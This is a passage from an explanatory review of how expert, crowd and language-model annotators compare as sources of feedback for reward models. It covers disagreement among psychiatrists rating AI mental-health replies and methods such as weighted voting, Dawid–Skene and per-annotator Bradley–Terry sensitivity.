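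Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests. It beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of contests by the visitors' votes and 87% to 89% by the students'. Ignoring ties, judges who voted for it at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 73% to 75% of the time, and visitors and students actually agreed 73% to 78% of the time. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, chance agreement would be 67% to 71%, and actual agreement was 74% to 83%. The votes correctly identified the stronger model, which is the purpose of a leaderboard. They are much weaker evidence that a visitor can tell which of two particular answers is better, and reward models are trained on judgements of that kind.

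### When lay people are the right judges

So far, I have treated a difference from the experts as a mistake, but sometimes a developer wants to know what non-experts think. Fiction is one example, as most of its readers have no training in writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words. In each pair, a trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, both imitating the same well-known author. The readers did not know which was which.

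When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the two groups disagreed about writing quality. The published odds ratios imply that the writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, both groups preferred the AI excerpt, the writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

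The writers' earlier dislike of the AI excerpts seems to have been related to style. The more confidently a detection program classed an excerpt as AI-generated, the less often the writers chose it, and clichés explained a modest part of this effect. The same signs barely affected general readers' choices. The detector recognised only 3% of the AI excerpts produced after fine-tuning.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in majority votes. Experts and lay judges differed by 38.7 percentage points on writing quality before fine-tuning and by 6.7 points afterwards. The 6.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but it came from only 90 comparisons per group. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had many more individual judgements, found that general readers still favoured the AI by a significantly wider margin than the writers did.

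Neither group's judgements of literary quality can be checked against a correct answer. The writers agreed with one another moderately well on the excerpts made without fine-tuning, with a kappa of 0.41, while the general readers reached only 0.08. The general readers' low agreement could mean that they were careless or that their tastes differed. A company selling stories to the public has good reason to train on the public's preferences, while one building a tool for teaching writers may prefer to train on the writers' preferences.

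In one emotional-support dataset that Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did on six of nine questions (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11). This counts in the crowd's favour if the aim is to make people feel supported. But Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree without any shared insight.

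A useful test is whether lay judges would change their minds if they knew what the expert knows. Someone who prefers a fluent answer about a drug would presumably reject it on learning that the dose is dangerous. They wanted a correct answer, so the expert's label represents their wishes better than their own vote. But someone who enjoys a story may still enjoy it after a novelist points out the clichés. In that case the reader's preference is the right target, because training on the novelist's would teach the model to please novelists instead.

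### Differences other than expertise

Studies that compare experts with crowd workers usually change several things at once:

| Study | Experts | Non-experts | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Three of the authors | One to eleven crowd workers per conversation | Number of raters, training |
| Freitag and colleagues | Three professional translators per segment | One crowd worker per segment | Number of raters |
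| Wu and Aji | 20 people with master's degrees | 377 crowd workers | Cost, number of comparisons |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Graduate students | Visitors to the website | Instructions, fact-checking |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 28 trained writers | 516 general readers | The writers had also written the human excerpts |

Studies differ in whom they call an "expert". Two of these studies used people with general academic training rather than specialists in the subject. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also describes its 58 human judges as expert-level because they were mostly graduate students. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviewed 63 datasets and found that an "expert" could be anyone from an undergraduate with modest training to a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice. Results for graduate students may reflect general education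 and diligence, but they don't show what a specialist such as a cardiologist would add.

Pay and motivation probably explain some of the gap. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, paid its experts $250 an hour. By contrast, *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that visitors to a public comparison site have no incentive to label correctly and may choose at random. Some crowd workers would surely take more care if they had the same pay and job security as experts, but none of the studies in the table tested this.

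More time is a reasonable substitute for expertise when an error is easy to look up, but a poor one when the annotator wouldn't know what to search for or couldn't understand the result. The students who checked the Chatbot Arena votes caught factual errors partly because they were told to look for them, and a conscientious visitor with a search engine might have done equally well. GPQA suggests that searching helps only up to a point, because non-experts who searched for more than half an hour scored just 9 percentage points above guessing.

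Better instructions can greatly increase agreement even among experts. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports that after its guidelines were improved, all the annotators agreed on the correctness of 75% of answers, up from 61%. If a study gave experts better guidelines than crowd workers, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the guidelines for an effect of expertise. Wu and Aji gave both groups the same instructions and still found a clear gap between them.

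Unequal numbers of raters matter less than they seem to. Of the four datasets in the empathy study, the crowd agreed best with the experts on the one that had only one crowd rating per conversation, with kappas of 0.37, 0.51 and 0.70 on its three questions. Those workers had received up to an hour of training with feedback, which may have helped, but the dataset also had simpler rating scales. Kumar and colleagues stress that even these trained workers were less reliable than the experts.

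I think the combined evidence supports a real advantage for experts in finding hidden errors. The advantage appeared in translation when both groups used the same rating scale, in factual answers when both had the same instructions, and in science questions even though the non-experts had plenty of time. But no single study gave both groups the same pay, time, instructions and number of raters, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

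### Language models against expert labels

If crowd workers miss too much and experts cost too much, a developer might use a language model instead. How well this works depends heavily on the task, and findings become outdated quickly. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave four models the guidelines that human experts had used to label documents in finance, law and biomedicine. The models' average rates of agreement with the experts' labels ranged from 57% to 68%.

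The same team tested newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), using 200 items from each of five datasets. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same label as the experts for 86.5% of contract clauses, but for only 47% of passages from court decisions, which it had to label by function. Models designed to reason at length were rarely significantly better. Letting three models discuss their answers improved accuracy, though one of them seldom changed its answer even when the others were right.

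These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The 2025 paper shows how far the models fell short of the experts, but it could not have shown a model outdoing them, because the experts' labels served as the answer key. It also left out crowd workers, on the grounds that they might not be able to do such specialised tasks satisfactorily, so it does not show whether the models would have been a better choice than a crowd.

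### From better labels to better models

Expert labels may not produce better models than crowd labels, even if they are more accurate, because training can tolerate a good deal of random error. Few studies come close to training the same model on the same items with each kind of label, and most of these involve small models that sort or label text rather than modern chatbots.

Comparisons of models trained on expert and crowd labels give mixed results. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) trained a model to recognise sentences that describe a cause of a medical condition. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.642 with crowd labels and 0.638 with expert labels. These scores are effectively equal, especially since the crowd figure uses whichever cut-off for accepting a label worked best. But in a study of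 abusive language by Waseem, cited in the 2020 review of datasets, systems trained on expert labels outperformed those trained on amateur labels.

Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) points out that in some of the work that found crowd and expert labels equivalent, a model needed only 300 examples to become very accurate. When a task is that easy, better labels can't help much. Non-experts may also be good enough at labelling chest drains, which are tubes visible on an X-ray. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), a model trained on their labels to detect the drains performed about as well when tested against expert labels as against non-expert ones. This may not hold for diagnosing disease, which is a very different task.

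Whether crowd labels help also depends on how many expert labels there are. *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (2021) trained models to find names in text. When experts had labelled only 1% or 5% of the sentences, adding crowd labels gave a better model than using the expert labels alone. When experts had labelled 25% or more, adding crowd labels made the model worse, apparently because the crowd's mistakes did more harm than the additional data did good.

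There is even less evidence comparing expert and crowd judgements for language models trained on preferences. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and automatic measures often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the best annotations can improve them further. This is plausible, but it is inferred from other work rather than tested in an experiment with two groups of annotators. The MultiPref dataset could support such an experiment because it has four labels for each comparison, from people with different levels of expertise. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref to test whether knowing the strength of a preference helps, not whether expert labels are more useful.

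*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) does not fill the gap, because it compares training methods rather than labels from people with different levels of expertise. The researchers trained models on more than 8,000 treatment records and had doctors review the results without knowing their source. A model given reinforcement learning after fine-tuning matched the recorded decisions slightly more often than one that was only fine-tuned (77.1% against 76.7%). But the doctors chose the fine-tuned model's plan as the best in 51.2% of cases, the reinforcement-learning model's in 26.2%, and the plan from the patient's actual record in 22.7%.

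The study therefore can't show whether expert labels train better models than crowd labels. It does show a problem with using experts' past decisions as gold labels. Models got higher accuracy scores for reproducing the recorded plans, but when the doctors compared those plans with the models' plans, they usually preferred one of the models'.

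## When experts disagree with one another

The comparisons so far have treated experts' judgements as the standard for everyone else's, which works only if the experts broadly agree. Professional training removes disagreements that come from not knowing something. Two pharmacists who look up the same maximum dose, for example, will usually give the same answer. But training also teaches people what to look for and how much it matters, and professionals from different backgrounds learn different things. Two lay readers might both find a reply to a depressed person kind, while one psychiatrist objects that the reply gives no crisis number and another objects that it would end the conversation.

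How much experts disagree depends heavily on the question. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists often differed when they graded the severity of diabetic eye damage, but their grades all agreed on whether the damage was serious enough for a referral in 588 of 669 eyes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between subject-matter experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that also divided language models. Agreement among non-experts fell in much the same way.

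### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate AI replies to invented messages about depression, psychosis, eating disorders, ADHD and other mental health conditions. The messages varied in severity and directness. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each wrote 90 of the 360 replies. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together, the psychiatrists independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

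The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, so real differences between the replies accounted for less than a third of the variation in scores. The researchers used a guideline that classes values below 0.40 as poor. The low values may partly reflect how similar the replies were. If nearly all the replies were competent, even small disagreements between raters would make up a large share of the variation. The experts in the empathy study agreed more, though their kappa isn't strictly comparable with an intraclass correlation.

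The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to messages about hallucinations, followed very closely by those about suicide and self-harm. On suicide, a typical score was 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' average, compared with 0.46 on ADHD, a modest but statistically significant difference. The six individual replies with the widest splits all concerned suicide or self-harm.

The psychiatrists agreed less than expected by chance on one factor, how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI and advised professional help (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203). Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But one rater's severity could also explain it. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A had given a 4. If three raters gave every reply fixed scores of 4, 4 and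 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them had ranked any reply above another. A fixed difference would disappear if the psychiatrists compared pairs of replies instead of scoring them, but the comparisons would not record C's main objection, that nearly all the replies were inadequate.

In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a coherent outlook. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might make a person close the chat and never try again. C stressed cultural context and the variety of possible readers. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply stated outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

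Psychiatrist C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, 4.7 and 4.8. A 5 on the study's rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C found the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did, even though C gave the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. The paper misreads the high scores as meaning that C saw the most potential harm.

The study had only three raters, so what look like differences between schools of psychiatry could be individual habits. All three trained in the United States. They judged single replies to synthetic prompts, without the history, body language or follow-up they would have with a patient. B pointed out that each rater had to imagine the person receiving the reply, and might imagine someone different. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study doesn't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. The researchers used the interviews to explain disagreements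 they had already measured, which may have made the three outlooks look tidier than they were. They present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

### What happens to opposed ratings in training

Suppose someone tells an AI that they no longer see the point of living. A brisk reply gives only a crisis number and a statement that it comes from an AI. One psychiatrist rates it 5 because it is safe and clear, while another rates it 1 because the person will feel dismissed. A warm reply that asks questions and leaves the crisis number for later gets a 1 from the first psychiatrist and a 5 from the second. Both replies average 3, the same as a vague reply that both psychiatrists rate 3.

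A reward model trained on the averages learns to score all three replies the same. If a slightly better vague reply earns 3.5 from both psychiatrists, training will favour it over the other two, and the resulting model will follow neither psychiatrist's practice. Averaging does less damage when the two approaches can be combined. A warm reply that gives the number early might get a 4 from both, and training would rightly favour it.

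Preference comparisons have the same problem. If experts split evenly between the brisk and the warm reply, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, and the ideal policy gives each reply as often as the starting model did, regardless of who is asking. If three experts out of five prefer the brisk reply and the starting model gave both equally often, the ideal policy with β = 0.25 gives the brisk one 84% of the time. If one of those three is replaced by someone who prefers the warm reply, the policy gives the warm one 84% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts helps only if there is a correct answer to measure their accuracy against.

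### Standards that shift or go unstated

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and market size. About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5% were unchanged, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough indication at best.

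The researchers also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, reproduce each expert's scores. They tested four methods, and even the best one for each expert matched the exact score only 23% to 46% of the time. One method edited a small part of the model using a few examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own written criteria made this method less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or their criteria, which they wrote after the original scoring, may be a poor description of how they scored. A stronger model might also make better use of the same descriptions.

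*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in two preference datasets before it was filtered out. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. The weighted kappas were 0.27 and 0.39, far below the 0.89 for the filtered labels in HelpSteer3-Preference.

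The researchers sorted samples of the divided pairs into ten possible causes, and a pair could have several. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. Other causes included formatting, ambiguous prompts and whether to refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the annotators. The datasets also consist mainly of general requests, so they can't show how often specialists disagree within their own field.

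Models trained or prompted in the usual way barely reflect these disagreements. An LLM judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, almost the same as for pairs on which they agreed (73.1%). Reward models trained on majority labels also favoured one answer about as strongly in both cases.

### Noise or a difference of standard

One view is that expert disagreement is mostly noise, which better instructions and more raters would reduce. There is good evidence that instructions matter. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators of medical summaries agreed more after the researchers clarified the instructions, and more again after discussing their remaining disagreements. They also agreed more on 15 documents they had not discussed, so they had learned something general rather than just giving way on particular cases. Poor instructions are also common. *Thomson*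 (2026) cites a review that found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale, in 77% of the guidelines it examined.

The psychiatrists' rubric had a gap of this kind. A score of 2 for boundaries meant that a reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 required the reply to state the AI's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. A reply that recommended a doctor, diagnosed nothing and never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have brought the psychiatrists closer to agreement, but no rewording could settle their disagreement about whether an AI must always give a disclaimer.

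The other possible explanation is that experts apply different values or professional standards, which a single label hides. Adding raters would then make the average more stable but not more meaningful. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, raising the psychiatrists' overall intraclass correlation from 0.27 to 0.75 would take about nine raters per reply, and reaching 0.75 for boundaries would take 32. If the psychiatrists belong to different schools, the resulting average would depend mostly on how many the developer hired from each school.

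The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to have the same experts rate the same cases again. If experts differ from their own earlier scores about as much as from their colleagues' scores, noise can explain most of the disagreement. This seems to be true of some borderline breast biopsies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice gave the same reading 53% of the time, and another that found 48% concordance between pathologists on such cases. In the paper's own analysis of doctors grading AI answers, missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect.

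Asking annotators to review their own reasons can also separate errors from real differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label whether one sentence followed from another and explain each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations anonymously, including their own. They stood by 89% of their own explanations. Removing the labels they no longer defended raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that their peers accepted raised it to 0.69. The last increase is partly automatic, because the peer check removes unpopular labels. After annotators withdrew their own mistakes, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8.

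By these tests, the psychiatry study gives good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards on boundaries. Random error would not lead C to give the same score to 332 of 360 replies, and C could explain the rule behind it. The evidence is weaker for the other factors. For active listening, the psychiatrists' average scores differed by only 0.4 points, but their scores for individual replies agreed poorly. Without repeat ratings, nobody can tell how much of that disagreement came from their outlooks and how much from inconsistency.

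### Remedies and their costs

A reward model can predict the range of scores that annotators would give instead of a single number. One version, by Zhang and colleagues, predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. This captures how much people disagree, but not always how their scores are distributed. If one annotator gives a 1 and another gives a 5, it would treat 3 as the most likely score, although neither gave it. Another version predicts a separate probability for each score from 1 to 5, so it can represent two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that real ratings often form clusters, and its model also learns distributions with several peaks.

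The version with separate probabilities was shown two pairs from HelpSteer2, one that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on. It identified the disputed pair 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The method requires several labels for each training example, which is expensive when the annotators are specialists. The developer must also decide what the model should do when experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues suggest more cautious behaviour or human review.

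Modelling each expert separately keeps their outlooks intact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes models that represent each annotator as a list of numbers learned from their labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), one reviewer found 45.5% of the explanations from a model trained to distinguish the annotators plausible for the person being imitated. The figure was 27.0% for prompting alone and 43.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the gain came from training on the annotators' data, not from distinguishing between them. Each expert has to label enough examples, and probably more as their views change. Somebody must also choose which expert's model to use. A crisis line can pick the outlook that suits its callers, but the choice is harder for a general chatbot because it's often unclear whether a user is curious or in danger.

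In adjudication, experts discuss cases they disagree on and try to reach a joint decision. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) studied 36 experts who reviewed 4,543 disputed classifications of sleep recordings. In an early session, some disagreements ended as soon as the experts adjusted how the screen displayed the signal. But the discussion also favoured dominant people and those seen as most expert, so the researchers hid the experts' identities in the final system. Some disagreements persisted after adjudication.

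Adjudication takes a lot of expert time. In *VariErr NLI*, four annotators each spent about 41 hours labelling and reviewing 500 short items, even though the review involved no discussion. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, because longer discussion might have led them to conform rather than find a better answer. This concern is reasonable when experts are judging whether an AI must give a disclaimer, but less so when they are judging whether a reply contains one.

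Developers can also state whose standard applies before labelling starts. Coyne argues that instructions such as "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or the community's view, and that this may partly explain low agreement. He recommends choosing the standard separately for each aspect of an answer. For example, a developer could ask pharmacists whether a dose is correct but set its own rule on disclaimers. This adds little to the cost of labelling, but the developer has to defend its choice openly and can't present its policy as the experts' verdict.

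Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical outlook before they begin scoring, so that there is a record of the standard behind each score. These statements may be incomplete, because the written criteria that Lin and colleagues collected were a poor guide to how most of their experts actually scored.

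## Combining labels from annotators of unequal reliability

When a question has a correct answer and some annotators are more accurate than others, a developer can decide how much each label should count. The simplest rule is to count all labels equally and take the majority. Weighting can't settle disagreements that arise because annotators apply different standards.

### Majority voting and shared errors

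Suppose eleven annotators each pick the better of two answers 65% of the time and make mistakes independently. The majority is then right about 85% of the time. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time on some class of hard questions, the majority is right only about 25% of the time on those questions. Adding votes also improves accuracy slowly when annotators are barely better than chance. A bound in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) implies that annotators who are right 55% of the time need about nine times as many votes as those who are right 65% of the time to guarantee the same accuracy.

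The 85% figure depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that some questions mislead most people, so that the eleven annotators are each right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but the majority is right only 62% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator. With more annotators, the majority's accuracy would approach 50%, because it would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) has a milder example with fourteen voters. Their vote is right 94% of the time if each voter is right 70% of the time on every question, but only 53% of the time on questions where each is right 51% of the time. If half the questions were of that kind and each voter were right 89% of the time on the rest, the voters' average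 accuracy would still be 70%, but the vote would be right only 76% of the time.

One way to measure the damage is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Kohli had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached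 about 94%.

Panels of ten people did better on Kohli's three datasets of this type, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. However, the correct answer for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators. An error that most of them shared would count as correct, so the human panels probably look more independent than they were.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates accuracy from the number of effective votes. For eleven annotators who are each right 65% of the time, it gives 85% with no correlation, 77% with a correlation of 0.1, and 68% with the 0.39 that Kohli found among language models. The approximation is rough. In the example with easy and hard questions, where the correlation is 0.27, it gives about 70%, but the true figure is 62%.

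### How much an expert's vote should count

If annotators' errors are independent and their accuracy is known, there is a best way to weight their votes. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and an annotator is right with probability p whichever it is. A vote for A then has probability p if A is correct and 1 − p if B is correct. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by p / (1 − p). Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each annotator gets this weight:

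weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights on each side and picks the answer with the larger total. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while a crowd worker who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. The expert outweighs three crowd workers who agree, since their total is 1.86. Four crowd workers have a total of 2.48 and outvote the expert, but their answer is still only 57% likely to be right. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so their vote for A is evidence for B.

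These weights would reverse the majority verdict in the earlier example, in which 56 of 80 crowd workers and 2 of 20 doctors preferred a dangerous answer about two medicines. If the crowd workers are usually right on 65% of questions and the doctors on 90%, the dangerous answer has a total weight of 39 and the safe one 54. But the formula also puts the odds in favour of the safe answer at more than four million to one, which is far too confident because it treats the crowd workers' votes as independent. If they were independent, 80 people with 65% accuracy would almost never cast 56 wrong votes, so the crowd workers evidently share an error on this question.

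### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers usually don't know how accurate their annotators are. They can test them on questions with known answers, but those are expensive to produce in specialist fields. Dawid and Skene published an alternative in 1979 that estimates both the correct answers and the annotators' accuracy from the labels alone.

Suppose one expert and four crowd workers each label the same 1,000 questions. The expert is right 90% of the time and each crowd worker 65%, independently, but the developer doesn't know this. The simplified form of the algorithm that Gao and Zhou (2013) analyse in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* assumes that each annotator has the same accuracy on every question. It can run as follows:

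1. Take the majority label on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Score each annotator against the provisional answers. The expert matches 83% of them and each crowd worker 72%.
3. Turn these scores into weights with the formula above, and use the weights to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct.
4. Score the annotators again using these probabilities, so that choosing an answer that is 97% likely to be correct counts as 0.97 of a correct label. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

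| Crowd workers who agree with the expert | Questions | Majority sides with | Chance the expert is right, first estimate | Chance the expert is right, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 162 | Expert | 99.5% | 99% |
| 3 | 357 | Expert | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 311 | Expert | 83% | 90% |
| 1 | 139 | Crowd workers | 42% | 72% |
| 0 | 31 | Crowd workers | 10% | 43% |

At first, when three crowd workers disagree with the expert and one other annotator, the algorithm chooses the three workers' answer. In the second round it switches to the expert's answer, by 51% to 49%. Its accuracy estimates then gradually settle at about 90% for the expert and 65% for each crowd worker. The algorithm can find these values because a more accurate annotator agrees with everyone a little more often. A crowd worker agrees with the expert on 62% of questions, but with another crowd worker on only 54.5%.

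In this example, the majority vote is right 84% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone, because three crowd workers can overrule the expert. The weighted vote is right 90.4% of the time, so the four crowd workers add less than half a percentage point to the expert's accuracy.

Gao and Zhou show how much the Dawid–Skene method can help when accurate annotators are rare. If 100 of 10,000 annotators are always right and the rest guess, a simple majority is right about 84% of the time. If only ten are always right, the majority is right about 54% of the time. With enough questions, the Dawid–Skene method can identify the accurate annotators by their agreement with one another.

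The original method also lets each annotator's error rate depend on the correct answer. This matters when annotators are better at recognising good work than bad. Kaufman found that programmers judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones accurately. At those rates, an approval multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 1.45 (0.74 / 0.51), while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 1.88 (0.49 / 0.26).

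### When the estimates go wrong

The Dawid–Skene method fails if most annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the four crowd workers always choose the longer answer, which is correct 60% of the time. They agree with one another on every question, and the expert agrees with them on 58%. The algorithm therefore rates the crowd workers as perfect and the expert as little better than chance. Its labels are right 60% of the time, although the expert alone would be right 90% of the time. More questions wouldn't help, since the crowd workers would agree on those too. A few dozen questions with known answers would expose the problem.

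A related ambiguity arises even when errors are independent. Accuracies of 90% and 65% fit the labels exactly as well as accuracies of 10% and 35% with every answer reversed. Gao and Zhou resolve this by assuming that annotators are right more than half the time on average. The algorithm can also converge to a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, added a step to find a good starting point.

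Kohli's results suggest that shared errors are a serious limit. On the main dataset, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. Weighting the language models by their measured accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers, reached only 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

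Specialisation causes a different failure. Gao and Zhou consider two groups of annotators, each right 80% of the time on its own type of question and guessing on the other. For example, half the annotators might be cardiologists and half dermatologists, with 9,900 questions about the heart and 100 about skin. The dermatologists guess on 99% of the questions, so their overall accuracy is about 50.3% and their weight is almost zero. The cardiologists' weight is more than 100 times as large, so their guesses decide the skin questions. A simple majority vote does better here because the guesses roughly cancel out and the specialists' votes decide both types of question.

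### Reliability in the preference model

A developer can also build reliability into the reward model's training, without first settling on one label per comparison. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone responds to a gap in scores in the same way. A simple extension gives each annotator k a separate sensitivity:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β_k (r_A − r_B))

This β_k is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the penalty in RLHF. If A's score is higher by 1, an annotator with a β of 2.20 prefers A 90% of the time and one with a β of 0.62 does so 65% of the time. These values of β match the log-odds weights because β times the score gap is the log-odds of choosing A. If the gap is 2, the two annotators prefer A 99% and 78% of the time. If it is 0.1, even the better annotator prefers A only 55% of the time. The model thus accounts for everyone finding close comparisons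 harder, which the simplified Dawid–Skene model does not.

During training, β also determines how strongly each label changes the scores. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a label from the annotator with a β of 2.20 pushes the scores apart about 3.5 times as strongly as one from the annotator with a β of 0.62. If an annotator's β is zero, their labels have no effect, and if it is negative, the model learns the opposite of what they chose.

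A single β per person is still too crude, because nobody is equally expert in everything. A cardiologist might deserve a β of 2.2 on heart failure, 1 on general medicine and 0 on software. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore made β depend on both the annotator and the pair being compared. Some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise, such as one between an answer about drug doses and one about a software bug, which a doctor and a programmer might both struggle to make.

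### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators have different strengths, a developer can send each comparison to the person best able to judge it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four simulated teachers on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. When the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, the average final reward was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it picked the teacher with the highest β for that comparison, the rewards were 756 and 890.

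The walking result is large and fairly stable, but the balancing result is less certain because its five runs varied widely. A more important limitation is that the algorithm used each teacher's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge can't be known for real people. Their results therefore show how much a developer could gain from perfect knowledge of the teachers' expertise. They also tried choosing pairs of similar clips, so that both would fall within one teacher's expertise. Alone, this helped with walking (950) but hurt balancing (580), possibly because very similar clips provide little new information. Combining it with a preference for pairs on which the model's predictions were uncertain gave 939 for walking and 794 for balancing.

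Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, addressed the harder problem of learning each teacher's reliability from the comparisons themselves. Their method trains one reward model along with a "trust" value for each teacher, which serves as β and can be negative. A teacher's trust value rose when their labels fitted the reward model learned from everyone, and fell when they didn't. The method could not compare teachers' votes on the same pair because each teacher labelled different pairs.

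With three reliable teachers and one who tended to prefer the worse clip, the method learned to reverse the fourth teacher's labels. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, it succeeded about 85% of the time. The best rival method succeeded roughly half as often, and standard training with equal weights stayed near zero. A consistently wrong teacher was more useful than one who guessed. On the walking task, with 500 comparisons, two reliable teachers and three who guessed produced a reward of 263. Replacing one guesser with a consistently wrong teacher raised it to 533.

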